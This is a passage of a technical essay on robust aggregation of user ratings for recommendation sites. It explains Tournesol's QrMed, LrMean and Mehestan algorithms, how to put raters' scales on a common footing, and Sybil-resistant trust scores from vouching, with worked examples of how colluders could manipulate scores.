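Good items with few ratings stay near the default. A group of n raters who agree on a score s can bring an item to s only if n is at least |s| / L. With L = 0.1, an item that everyone rates 3 needs thirty ratings to reach that score. With only five, it scores 0.5 and ranks below an item that twenty people rated 0.6. QrMed also loses information about how much the first few raters liked an item, since five ratings of 1 and five ratings of 9 both produce 0.5.

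Colluders can still distort a score in proportion to their number. If thirty accounts find an unrated item and all report 10, its score rises to 3. Any rule that treats raters equally and uses only the item's own ratings has this problem, because thirty fake enthusiasts submit the same reports as thirty real ones. To tell them apart, a site needs other information about the accounts, which it can use to set their weights.

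### The penalty as a set of phantom votes

The penalty turns out to be a set of phantom votes in disguise. Spread phantom votes evenly along the line from −B to B, with a density of 1/(2L) per unit of score. For L = 0.1, that is five phantoms per unit. For any z between −B and B, the total distance from z to the phantoms is

(1/(2L)) × ∫ |z − t| dt = (1/(2L)) × (z² + B²) = z² / (2L) + a constant

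where the integral runs from −B to B. The constant doesn't affect which z is best. Minimising QrMed's expression is therefore the same as minimising the total distance to the real and phantom votes together, and the point that does so is their median. The phantoms only need to extend beyond every score that the raters could reach, which is never more than L times their total weight.

For n raters of weight 1, this fits the formula from Moulin's theorem. If k raters report something extremely high and the rest something extremely low, the forces balance at L × (2k − n). These are the positions of the n + 1 phantoms:

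QrMed = med(r₁, …, rₙ, −nL, −(n − 2)L, …, (n − 2)L, nL)

With five ratings of 1 and L = 0.1, the phantoms are at −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The median of the eleven values is 0.5, as in the table.

QrMed is therefore strategyproof for a single item if the weights are fixed and preferences are single-peaked. In the force picture, a rater who wants a higher score already pulls upwards with their full weight, so exaggerating adds nothing, and reporting a value below the score would pull it down. The same reasoning applies when raters have unequal weights.

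When an item has only one rater, the phantom votes are at −L and L, so the score must stay between them. As more raters arrive, the phantoms cover a wider range, but neighboring phantoms stay 2L apart. Placing all the fixed votes at the default score also limits a lone rater, but the score then jumps once real ratings outnumber the fixed votes. Spreading the phantoms out replaces that jump with small steps.

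Like those fixed votes, QrMed isn't consistent in Jennings and colleagues' sense. If two groups of five raters all report 1, QrMed returns 0.5 for each group but 1 for the two groups combined.

As with the median, this doesn't stop a rater from lying to change an item's rank or from opening more accounts. The guarantee also fails if a rater's reports can affect the scale the site uses to read the ratings. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, uses raters' reports to adjust one another's scales before it applies QrMed, so this proof doesn't cover it.

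### Choosing L and the default

Suppose a site promotes an item once its score reaches T, and each rater can add at most L to that score. Its operators want n honest enthusiasts to be enough to promote an item, and F colluders to be too few. On an item with no other ratings, this requires n × L ≥ T and F × L < T, so L must be at least T/n and less than T/F. Such an L exists only if n is larger than F. Adjusting L changes how many raters an item needs, but it can't make honest raters count for more than an equal number of dishonest ones.

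Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the software that has scored videos on Tournesol since September 2023 and explain how they chose L. The software converts a score x into a displayed score of 100x / √(1 + x²), which lies between −100 and 100. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos with a displayed score below 20, or x below about 0.204. Hoang and colleagues compared three values of L. The figures below follow from these formulas if each contributor has weight 1 and pulls the score upwards with full force.

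| L | Highest displayed score with two contributors | With three | Contributors needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 28.7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 2 |

Hoang and colleagues worried that with L = 0.05, only videos with very many contributors would get a noteworthy score. With L = 0.2, three contributors could push a video's score past 40. They chose 0.1, which prevents two contributors from getting a video recommended on their own, and they note that Tournesol may change the value as it becomes more important.

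Anyone willing to recruit two friends can still gather the three supporters needed. Under QrMed, one hostile contributor can also bring a video with three supporters down from 28.7 to 19.6, just below the threshold.

Hoang and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 artificial users and 50 items, in which untrustworthy users had the opposite of the trustworthy users' typical preferences. They tried values of L from 0.1 to 3 and measured how closely the final scores matched the true ones. Larger values gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, while smaller values gave more protection when fewer were. This confirms the tradeoff, but a real site can't use these results to choose the best L because it doesn't know its share of untrustworthy users.

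A cap of 0.1 means little until the site has fixed the unit in which scores are measured. On Tournesol, some users' scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The software therefore divides all scores by a robust measure of spread, chosen so that about 90% of them lie within one unit of the middle. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would let a few extreme users enlarge the unit and compress everyone else's scores into a narrow range.

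A site needs to choose the default as carefully as L. On a scale from 0 to 10, it can subtract a default of 5 from every rating, compute QrMed and add the 5 back. With L = 0.5, an item whose only rating is 474 then scores 5.5. An item with ratings of 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 scores 6, below its median of 7.

Tournesol's contributors mostly choose good videos to compare, so using the average rated video as the default would wrongly make a video that nobody had looked at seem as good as a typical recommendation. Hoang and colleagues instead shift the scale so that about 15% of scores for rated videos fall below zero, because they assume that 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. They chose 15% by looking at how it spread out the scores. Most users' scores appeared near 50, which left room above them for the best videos.

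A low default score suits a site that decides what to promote, because an item without ratings isn't promoted. A site that removes items with low scores should set its default well above the removal threshold, or a few hostile raters could get a new item removed.

### Favouring items that nearly everyone likes

The median can give an item a high score even if almost half the raters hate it. Tournesol therefore uses a regularised version of the 20th percentile, the score with 20% of the weight below it and 80% above. Raters below the current score pull it down with their full weight, while raters above pull it up with a quarter of theirs. Without the spring, the two pulls balance when four times as much weight lies above the score as below. Since no rater's pull exceeds their weight, the proof for QrMed still applies and the cap is still L.

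The formulas in *Solidago* need a correction before anyone implements them. The method has a parameter α, which Tournesol set to 0.2. With that value, the definition in the main text produces the 80th percentile, because it gives full force to raters above the score. The appendix gives full force to raters below the score and proves that the method approaches the α-quantile, here the 20th percentile, when many people take part. That proof also reverses the signs of both groups' pulls. The stated aim of favouring consensus also requires the 20th percentile, so an implementer should swap the factors min{1, (1 − α)/α} and min{1, α/(1 − α)} in the main definition.

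The difference matters a great deal for polarising items. Suppose 100 people rate each of two items, with L = 0.1.

| Rule | All 100 rate it 1 | 60 rate it 3, 40 rate it −2 |
|---|---|---|
| QrMed | 1 | 2 |
| Regularised 20th percentile | 1 | −2 |
| Main definition as printed, α = 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

QrMed and the uncorrected definition both rank the polarising item above the consensual one, and the uncorrected definition favours it more strongly. The 20th percentile ranks the consensual item higher.

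Hoang and colleagues tested the effect of α on 484 Tournesol videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. They set L to 100 so that the cap would have little influence, and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8. The videos that lost the most places were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat, which are the kind α is meant to affect. This doesn't show that the resulting recommendations are better, since a video can be divisive because it is accurate about something many people would rather not hear.

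Favouring consensus also makes sabotage easier. If 100 people rate an item at 1, it takes more than 90 hostile raters at −1 to bring QrMed below 1. Under the regularised 20th percentile, 16 hostile raters lower the score to 0.9, and 25 lower it to 0. Promotion becomes harder, since a supporter of weight 1 now adds only 0.025 to a new video's score. With L = 0.1, such a video would need nine supporters to reach Tournesol's threshold, instead of the three that Hoang and colleagues calculated from the cap alone.

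The software also allows for uncertainty. Tournesol's contributors mostly compare videos, so each contributor's score for a video is an estimate, and it may rest on a single comparison. Hoang and colleagues replace the distance |z − θₙ| with

√(Δ² + (z − θₙ)²) − Δ

where Δ is the uncertainty of the estimate, which can differ on its two sides. At a distance d from the estimate, the contributor pulls with a fraction d / √(Δ² + d²) of their usual force. That fraction is about 10% when d is a tenth of Δ, 71% when d equals Δ and 95% when d is three times Δ. Contributors with vague estimates therefore have little say over scores close to their own, but they can still object with nearly full force to a score that is far off. Allouah and colleagues suggest a similar method, which uses the average distance from z to all the values that the rater's true score might take.

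Both methods preserve the cap, because the pull never exceeds the rater's weight. But the pull now depends on distance, which again gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a video's only contributor has an estimated score of 1 with an uncertainty of 2. With L = 0.1 and the median version of the rule, the video scores 0.043. If the contributor could push their estimate to 100 with the same uncertainty, the video would score 0.1, which is closer to the score of 1 they want.

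### Getting the exact mean from enough raters

With many raters, QrMed behaves like a median, but some calculations need a mean. Means have the convenient property that the mean of a set of sums equals the sum of the means, which isn't true of medians. Allouah and colleagues rely on this property when they put raters on a common scale, so they designed a capped version of the mean, the Lipschitz-robustified mean or LrMean. It has four steps:

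1. Compute QrMed with L/4 in place of L, and use the result as a centre.
2. Multiply the raters' total weight by L/4 to get a radius.
3. Move any rating that lies farther from the centre than the radius to the nearest point within it.
4. Take the weighted mean of the results.

The radius grows with the number of raters, so LrMean accepts a wider range of values from a large group than from a small one. With L = 0.1 and a single rating of 10, the centre and the radius are both 0.025, and the score is 0.05. With twenty ratings of 1 and twelve of −1, the centre is 0.2 and the radius is 0.8. LrMean raises the ratings of −1 to −0.6, which gives a score of 0.4, while the true mean is 0.25. With fifty ratings of 1 and thirty of −1, the proportions are the same but the radius is 2, so LrMean adjusts no ratings and returns the true mean of 0.25, whereas QrMed would return 1.

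An extra rater of weight 1 can shift the mean by at most L. Adding the rater can move the centre by at most L/4 and changes the radius by L/4, and each of these changes can shift the mean by at most L/4. The new rating itself can shift the mean by at most another L/2, because it can't be farther from the centre than the radius.

LrMean equals the ordinary mean if all ratings lie between −Δ and Δ and the total weight is at least 8Δ / L. Here Δ is the largest size a rating can have, not an uncertainty. The centre then lies in the same range, so every rating is within 2Δ of it, and the radius is at least 2Δ. For ratings between −1 and 1 with L = 0.1, the guarantee requires 80 raters of weight 1. The designer doesn't have to know Δ in advance. Extreme reports from a few malicious raters have little effect. If 99 people rate an item 0 and one rates it 1,000, the mean is 10 and LrMean is 0.025.

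Another error in *Solidago*'s description of this method is that it computes the centre with 4L instead of L/4. The centre alone could then move by 4L, and the proof would no longer work.

Most videos on Tournesol receive far fewer than eighty ratings, so LrMean would rarely give the exact mean of a video's ratings there. It works better for quantities that depend on many people's ratings, such as how harsh or generous a particular rater is. A site can estimate this by comparing the rater with everyone who has rated some of the same items.

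## Putting raters who use different scales on a common one

A site that takes the median or QrMed of an item's ratings assumes that a 7 means the same thing from every rater. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a lenient reviewer who only gives scores from 0.6 to 1 and a strict one who stays between 0 and 0.4. If both review every paper, the strict reviewer lowers every average by a similar amount and the ranking barely changes. But if they review different papers, the lenient reviewer's worst paper scores higher than the strict reviewer's best.

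Raters also differ in how far they spread their scores. "Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9" gives an example in which one person's 2 and 3 mean the same as another's 1 and 9. The usual linear correction multiplies a rater's scores by a scaling factor s and adds a shift τ. Multiplying by 8 and subtracting 15 turns 2 into 1 and 3 into 9, but it also turns 4 into 17. If the scale ends at 10, no linear correction fits this pair of raters beyond those two scores.

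Wang and Shah think real differences between raters are often too complicated for linear corrections, and that most raters give too few scores to estimate even a linear correction. They cite John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found that it generally did significant harm.

When raters use different scales, a common response is to keep only each rater's ranking of the items and discard the scores. But if two reviewers have read one paper each, their rankings can't be used to compare the papers, and a site that relies on rankings has to guess. Wang and Shah prove that using the scores is still a little better than guessing. Their method picks the higher-scored paper with probability (1 + w(d)) / 2, where d is the gap between the two scores and w is an increasing function such as d / (1 + d).

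Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.8 higher than the other, and the method picks correctly 72% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, that paper scores 0.4 higher, and the method picks correctly 36% of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, the method is right 54% of the time. It beats guessing however distorted the scales are, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores and papers are assigned at random. Assignment isn't random on a video site, where people choose what to watch.

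### Recovering an opinion that everyone shares

Allouah and colleagues accept the linear assumption and ask what a good rule should achieve under it. They treat two sets of scores as the same opinion if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In their example, all raters agree on four items, but half have rated only the first three and the other half only the last three.

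| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 1 reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Group 2 reports | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean of the reports | −3 | −1 | 2 | 6 |

Group 1 reports the true score minus 1, and group 2 reports twice the true score plus 2. The means are in the right order, but the distances between them are wrong. Item 4's true score is one point above item 3's, but their means differ by four points.

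Allouah and colleagues call a rule sparsely unanimous if, for every set of true scores, there is a number N₀ such that the rule recovers those scores, up to a scaling factor and a shift, whenever

- each rater's reports equal s × true score + τ on the items they rated, where s is positive and both numbers can differ between raters;
- every two raters are comparable, meaning that they have both rated some pair of items and each gave the two items different scores;
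- at least N₀ raters have scored each item.

N₀ may depend on the true scores but not on who rated what. This is a weak requirement for a rule, since it assumes that nobody lies or even disagrees. But it also makes the strong assumption that every pair of raters has rated some of the same items. On a platform as sparse as Tournesol, many pairs of users probably have no video in common.

### Why adjusting each rater separately fails

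Min-max normalisation stretches each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. In the example, group 1's reports become 0, 1/3 and 1, and group 2's become 0, 2/3 and 1. The averages for the four items are then 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1, but the true scores on the same scale are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. Adding more raters to the two groups doesn't change these averages.

The error can be much worse. In their proof, Allouah and colleagues take items whose true scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every rater scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. A rater who also scores item 3 reports 1, 2 and 3, which normalise to 0, 0.5 and 1. A rater who also scores item 100 reports 1, 2 and 100, which normalise to 0, 0.01 and 1. Every item from 3 to 100 ends up with a score of 1.

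These raters are all honest and comparable, and each item can have any number of them, so no N₀ is large enough. The correlation between the averaged scores and the true ones is 0.24 with 100 items and 0.02 with 10,000.

The theorem covers any normalisation that handles each rater's scores separately, doesn't depend on the scale the rater used, treats all items alike and doesn't jump when a score changes slightly. Examples include min-max normalisation, and subtracting a rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The theorem holds whether the next step is to take the mean, the median or QrMed of each item's normalised scores.

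A successful rule therefore has to adjust each rater's scale using other people's ratings. This is easy in the counterexample because everyone has rated items 1 and 2, so a site could rescale each rater's scores to make the gap between those items the same for everyone. But Allouah and colleagues warn that methods built on chosen reference items or reference raters usually can't cap a rater's influence, because the scores jump when the chosen set changes.

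### Mehestan, step by step

Mehestan lets each rater vote on the scale of every other rater comparable to them. In the formulas below, LrMean is the capped mean and QrMed is the regularised median from the previous section, both run with L/7 in place of L.

Min-max normalisation rescales each rater's scores separately, turning rater n's rating of item a into a value xₙ(a) between 0 and 1. If a rater gave every item the same score, all their normalised ratings are 0.

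**2. Find each rater's scaling factor.** For each comparable rater m, compute

sₙₘ = average of |xₘ(a) − xₘ(b)| / |xₙ(a) − xₙ(b)|

over the pairs of items a and b that both of them rated and that each scored differently. This ratio is m's implicit vote on how much to stretch n's scores. The votes combine into

sₙ = 1 + LrMean of all the values sₙₘ − 1

so a rater with nobody to compare with keeps a factor of 1.

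**3. Find each rater's shift.** For each rater m who shares at least one item with n, compute

τₙₘ = average of sₘxₘ(a) − sₙxₙ(a)

over the items they share, and let τₙ be the LrMean of these values.

**4. Score each item.** The score of item a is the QrMed of sₙxₙ(a) + τₙ over everyone who rated it.

Two equally large groups from the counterexample show how the scaling factors work. One group rated items 1, 2 and 3, and the other rated items 1, 2 and 11. After step 1, the gap between items 1 and 2 is 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Members of the first group therefore vote to multiply the second group's scores by 5, and members of the second vote to multiply the first group's by 1/5. Members of each group vote for a factor of 1 for their own group. If there are enough raters for LrMean to return the plain mean, the first group's factor is 0.6 and the second's is 3. The gap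 between items 1 and 2 is then 0.3 for everyone, and items 1, 2, 3 and 11 have scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 3, which are the true scores in different units.

In the four-item example, both groups' items span three true points, so all the scaling factors are 1 and only the shifts matter.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 after step 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | |
| Group 2 after step 1 | | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
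| Group 1 after step 3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | |
| Group 2 after step 3 | | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

On the two items they share, group 2's scores are a third of a point below group 1's. Half the votes are for lowering group 1's scores by 1/3 and half are for leaving them unchanged, so they go down by 1/6. Group 2's scores go up by 1/6. The groups now agree, and the distances between neighbouring items are in the true ratio of 1 to 2 to 1.

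### How the shared scale opens new attacks

When raters can influence one another's scales, a manipulator can weaken an opponent's ratings without disputing any particular item. Allouah and colleagues describe someone who disagrees with rater n's preference for item a over item b and tries to shrink n's scale until n seems almost indifferent between the two items.

A manipulator can use the normalisation in step 1 to distort other raters' scales. If they rate an obscure item at −1,000 and everything else normally, min-max normalisation compresses all their other scores into a narrow range just below 1. Every ratio they contribute in step 2 is then close to 0, which is a vote to shrink the spread of everyone else's scores. The opposite attack, stretching other raters' scores, is more powerful under a plain mean. Suppose n placed two items only 0.01 apart after normalisation, and the manipulator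 places the same two at 0 and 1. The manipulator's vote is then 100. If the other ninety-nine votes are all 1, the plain mean is 1.99, so a single person has nearly doubled the spread of n's scores.

LrMean prevents this by letting a rater of weight 1 change any scaling factor by at most L/7. With L = 0.1, that is about 0.014, so shrinking another rater's factor from 1 to 0 takes at least 70 hostile accounts of weight 1. A manipulator can also attack shifts by rating shared items so that another rater appears much too harsh or much too generous, and LrMean limits that too.

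The divisor of 7 comes from adding up everything that one rater can do:

- Normalised scores lie between 0 and 1, so changing a scaling factor by L/7 changes any stretched score by at most L/7.
- Each τₙₘ compares two stretched scores, so these changes can alter it by 2L/7. LrMean can at most double a change in its inputs, which makes 4L/7, and the rater's own vote on the shift adds L/7.
- A rater can therefore move other people's adjusted scores by up to L/7 + 5L/7 = 6L/7. QrMed never amplifies a change in its inputs, and the rater's own rating of the item adds the last L/7.

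The total is L, so Mehestan as a whole keeps the cap. Unlike QrMed alone, though, it lets raters affect items they have never rated. A rater can move the score of such an item by up to 6L/7, because they help set the scale of the people who did rate it. Dividing L also makes the last step slower to respond. With L = 0.1, lifting a new item's score to 0.5 takes at least 35 raters, compared with 5 under plain QrMed.

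### How many raters the guarantee needs

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is sparsely unanimous and give a sufficient number of raters per item:

N₀ = (8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1, the formula gives 80 × 16 = 1,280 raters for every item. The average Tournesol video appears in about 11 comparisons, some of them by the same person.

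Scaling factors can be as large as the ratio of the gaps, and shifts can be as large as the square of that ratio. The square matters because LrMean returns the exact mean when the total weight is at least 8 / L times the largest input. The proof applies this condition with the full L, but the algorithm runs LrMean with L/7. With L/7, the same argument gives 56 / L instead of 8 / L, or 8,960 raters per item in the example.

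These are worst-case figures, and working through the example by hand gives a much smaller one, 82 raters in each group. With that many, LrMean returns the exact mean and QrMed reaches 7/6 for item 4, the score that needs the most support, so Mehestan recovers the true scores exactly. But most Tournesol videos have far fewer than even 82 raters.

The formula also requires many more raters when two items are nearly tied. If the true scores range from 0 to 10 and two items differ by only 0.01, it requires 80 million raters per item. Few sites need to get such a small difference exactly right, so the guarantee is of little use for judging how well Mehestan does when roughly correct scores are good enough. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could allow a tighter cap without requiring more raters.

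### The experiment with synthetic raters

To measure approximate accuracy, the researchers simulated 150 raters and 300 items whose true scores followed a normal distribution. Each honest rater reported the true scores after scaling and shifting them by their own random amounts. The researchers varied the density (the chance that a rater scores a given item) from about 2.5% to 20%. To imitate people who see only part of the range, they also deleted scores for the best fifth of items from half the raters and scores for the worst fifth from the other half. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and measured the correlation between each method's output and the true scores.

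| Method | Honest raters only | With malicious raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median of raw scores | fails | fails |
| Min-max, then median | best at the lowest densities, never fully accurate | not the focus of the comparison |
| Mehestan without a cap | accurate once density is high enough | does poorly |
| Mehestan with L = 0.1 | slightly less accurate than without a cap | tolerates them better |

Min-max does better at the lowest densities because Mehestan has almost nothing to compare. Two raters must share two items to be comparable, but at a density of 2.5% they share only about 0.13 on average. At 10%, they share about two. A new site with few ratings may therefore be better off normalising each rater separately at first. Allouah and colleagues expect other methods that normalise raters separately to perform about as well as min-max.

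Mehestan had a larger advantage in extra simulations. When the true scores included extreme outliers, min-max bunched all the other items together and did very badly, while Mehestan was less affected. It was also less affected when each rater saw only the top 60% or the bottom 60% of items.

In the tests with malicious raters, density was 10% and up to about 14% of raters were malicious. The malicious raters scored every item, so at the highest share they outnumbered honest raters about two to one on a typical item. But they all submitted the same random scores, which is a mild attack compared with deliberately flattening an opponent's scale. The honest raters also agreed perfectly and differed only in the linear way that Mehestan assumes. The experiment therefore shows that Mehestan can handle missing ratings and noise, but not how it handles real disagreement or the irregular scales that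 Wang and Shah describe.

The small loss from setting L = 0.1 is also surprising. At a density of 10%, about twelve honest raters score each item, so the published formulas would keep every score below 0.18, even though the adjusted ratings span roughly one unit. Most items' scores would then depend mainly on how many people had rated them. The experiment may have applied the cap more loosely than the formulas do.

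### When raters disagree

Sparse unanimity guarantees nothing if even one rater dissents. A natural stronger goal, which Allouah and colleagues call sparse majority, is to recover any opinion shared by a majority of sufficiently active raters, whatever the others report. They conjecture that no rule that caps each rater's influence can guarantee this, but they state the idea only informally and don't prove it.

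In Mehestan, honest raters' votes on each other's scales are consistent because their scores all describe the same opinion. A dissenter's votes depend on which items they share with each person, so they may stretch one honest rater's scale and shrink another's. Honest raters' scores can then disagree after step 3. If the conjecture is right, no better way of combining the votes will fully solve this, and a site that wants a cap has to give up the guarantee that the result will reflect a majority's opinion.

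### What Tournesol changed

Tournesol's software uses an adapted version of Mehestan. Hoang and colleagues explain that most users are far less active than the guarantee requires, and that the original algorithm was too slow for frequent updates on a four-core server. In the worst case, the original algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of raters times the square of the number of items.

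The main change is that only 100 calibration raters set the common scale. Among users with a trust score of at least 0.1, these are the ones who have compared the most videos. The software first reconciles their scales with one another, then fits everyone else's to theirs. An ordinary user is much more likely to have compared some of the same videos as one of these 100 raters than as another ordinary user.

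The software also skips min-max normalisation, because scores estimated from comparisons already have a reasonable spread. Without normalisation, a user's scores can be large, so a small change in their scaling factor could move those scores a long way. The software compensates by dividing the cap on each user's scaling factor by the size of their largest score.

When it compares two users' scales, it counts only pairs of videos for which each user's scores differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty. It then takes a loosely capped QrMed of the ratios between the two users' gaps, instead of their average, so that one odd pair of videos has less effect. It also carries the uncertainty of each adjustment through to the final score.

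QrMed also replaces LrMean for combining the calibration raters' votes. The proof of sparse unanimity then no longer holds, because it relies on LrMean returning an exact mean.

Hoang and colleagues tested the scaling step on 100 items and 30 simulated users who preferred to rate items they liked. The stronger this preference, the less accurate the final scores, especially when a tight cap on the scaling step left users' scales almost unadjusted. The caps ranged from 1 to 100, all much looser than the 0.1 that Tournesol uses when it combines users' scores for a video.

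Choosing 100 people also brings back the problem with reference raters, because a newcomer who joins the group pushes someone else out and may shift the scale for everybody. Hoang and colleagues prove caps for the individual steps but leave a guarantee for the whole system to future work. To influence the common scale, a rater must compare a great many videos and reach the required trust score, so much of the protection depends on how Tournesol assigns trust.

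## Deciding how much each account counts

QrMed and Mehestan limit how far one account can move a score, but neither stops a person from opening more accounts. Someone with k accounts of weight 1 can move a score by up to k × L. If each account costs c, moving a score by d costs at least c × d / L, which is zero if accounts are free. Otherwise, a site can raise the cost by lowering L, but each item then needs more honest raters too.

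Douceur studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where one computer can pose as many. *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification, in which a trusted authority gives each person exactly one identity, as the only approach that could eliminate the problem completely, but notes that the authority still has to make sure nobody gets two identities.

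### What makes a second account expensive

Each of the usual checks makes extra accounts harder to get, and each keeps out some honest people.

| Check | What a second account takes | Honest people it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Email address at an approved domain | A second address from an approved institution | Anyone who doesn't work or study at one |
| Phone number | Another number, often cheap | People who share a phone or won't give out their number |
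| Proof of work or stake | More computing power or money | People with little of either |
| Vouching | Another member willing to vouch | People who know nobody on the site |
| Proof of personhood | Fooling the identity check | People who can't or won't take the check |

The Tournesol platform decides how much to trust an account by its email domain and by whether other members vouch for it. It trusts addresses at who.int, the World Health Organization's domain, but not at proton.me, where anyone can easily open several accounts. *Tournesol* acknowledges that relying on trusted domains excludes most of humanity, so the platform also accepts vouching. The paper rejects proof of work and proof of stake because they favour the rich, and a rich enough attacker can still buy influence. Proof of personhood, which gives every human a single credential, is fairer, but nobody has found an easy way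 to run it at scale.

A strict check can do as much damage as the fake accounts it removes. Suppose 20 honest people rate a video 1, but only two of them have an email address the site approves. With L = 0.1, QrMed would give the video a score of 1 using all 20 ratings, but only 0.2 using the two that pass the check. Because ratings are already sparse, sites have a reason to give doubtful accounts a small weight instead of none.

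### Spreading trust through vouches

Solidago, Tournesol's software, gives every user a trust score between 0 and 1. The algorithm, LipschiTrust, starts from users with approved email addresses, the trusted seeds. They have a pretrust of 1, and everyone else has 0. A vouch states that another member is a human who uses only one active account. The trust of user v is

trust(v) = min{1, pretrust(v) + 0.8 × Σ trust(u) / (5 + kᵤ)}

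where the sum covers everyone who vouches for v, and kᵤ is the number of people u vouches for.

The 5 is a "sink", which works as if every user also gave five vouches to nobody. Without any dilution, a malicious user could create unlimited trust by vouching for more and more fake accounts. Dividing a fixed amount of trust among a user's vouchees would prevent that, but a second vouch would then halve the value of the first, and people might stop vouching. With the sink, a fully trusted user's first vouch is worth 0.8/6 = 0.133, and a second lowers it only to 0.8/7 = 0.114.

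The factor of 0.8 makes trust fade with distance from the seeds. Someone whose only vouch comes from a fully trusted user who vouches for no one else has a trust of 0.133. If that person vouches for one other person, the second person gets 0.018.

Clipping at 1 stops popular users from becoming too powerful. Suppose 50 fully trusted users each vouch only for the same person. Their vouches add up to 6.67, but that person's trust stays at 1, so the person's own vouches count no more than those of any other fully trusted user. Hoang and colleagues adapted the method from EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks that works like Google's PageRank. They found that neither EigenTrust nor its variants guaranteed a limit on one user's influence.

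Because each person's trust depends on other people's, the software starts with the pretrust values and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round cuts the upper bound on the remaining error by a fifth. For 10,000 users, 124 rounds are enough to bring the total error below Tournesol's tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

### How much trust one person can create

Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can change everyone's trust scores by a combined total of at most

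0.8 / (1 − 0.8) × the user's trust = 4 × the user's trust

where the user's trust is what they would have without making any vouches. The proof follows the trust outwards. A user with trust 1 can pass on at most 0.8 in total, because their vouches' weights add up to less than 1. The people who receive it can pass on at most 0.8 of that, which is 0.64, and so on. The series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. Clipping can only make the changes smaller.

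The table below shows what happens when a trusted user vouches for fake accounts that have no other support. In the last column, every fake account also vouches for all the others.

| Fake accounts | Trust of each, no further vouches | Total | Total if they vouch for one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.0076 | 0.76 | 3.20 |

Unless the fake accounts vouch for one another, going from 5 accounts to 100 less than doubles the total. If they do vouch for one another, 1,000 accounts reach 3.90, and no number of accounts can exceed 4. These figures use a pretrust of 1, as in the definition. Hoang and colleagues' simulations and *Tournesol* both use 0.8. That value would make every figure in the table a fifth lower if nobody else vouches for the user.

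The limit on total trust gives less protection where the software uses a threshold. Tournesol's calibration raters, for instance, need a trust of only 0.1. A dishonest trusted user can give 13 fake accounts a trust of 0.102 each by vouching for all of them and having them all vouch for one another. All 13 would qualify if they compared enough videos. A higher threshold would make this harder, but would also disqualify honest users who have only one or two vouches.

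An honest newcomer needs eight vouches to reach a trust of 1 and count fully, even if everyone vouching for them is fully trusted and vouches for nobody else. If each of those people vouches for five users in total, the newcomer needs thirteen. Users have positive trust only if a chain of vouches connects them to a seed, so fake accounts without such a chain have no trust, however many there are. Honest people who know nobody on the platform also have none. Each extra vouch slightly dilutes a user's earlier ones, but Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches, taken together, never leave anyone with less trust than if the user had made none. This applies to the user's own trust too, so people who sell vouches have at least as much trust as if they had never vouched.

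### A small allowance for untrusted raters

Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have some influence as well. Solidago therefore sets a minimum weight for each item and raises every rater below it to that minimum. The excess is the total weight this adds beyond the raters' trust scores. For each item, the software picks the largest minimum, up to 1, that keeps

excess ≤ 2 + 0.1 × trusted weight

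where the trusted weight is the sum of the trust scores of everyone who rated the item.

Suppose ten users with a trust of 1 have rated a video. The trusted weight is 10, so the excess can't be more than 3.

| Raters with zero trust | Weight of each | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 3 |

With L = 0.1, the excess can shift the video's raw score by at most 0.3, no matter how many accounts share it. If the trusted weight is zero, the excess is at most 2 and the shift is at most 0.2. Under QrMed, a shift of 0.2 gives a displayed score of 19.6, just below Tournesol's recommendation threshold of 20.

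Honest people with zero trust share the allowance with fake accounts. If 30 of these people rate the video, each has a weight of 0.1. When 270 fake accounts join them, each account's weight drops to 0.01, and the honest group's total falls from 3 to 0.3, even if the fake accounts don't dispute any of the group's ratings.

The allowance also makes it fairly easy to bury a video, because Tournesol favours consensus. Under its regularised 20th percentile, a supporter pulls with only a quarter of an opponent's force. If ten fully trusted users rate a video 1, its score is 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25, displayed as 24. If a crowd of free accounts with a total weight of 3 then rates it −1, the score falls to 0.1 × (2.5 − 3) = −0.05 and the video is no longer recommended. The attack raises the number of trusted supporters a video needs to be recommended from nine to 27. Under QrMed, the number would rise only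 from three to five. These figures assume that each rater's opinion is certain enough to pull with full force, but they suggest that a site using a low percentile should set an allowance smaller than 2.

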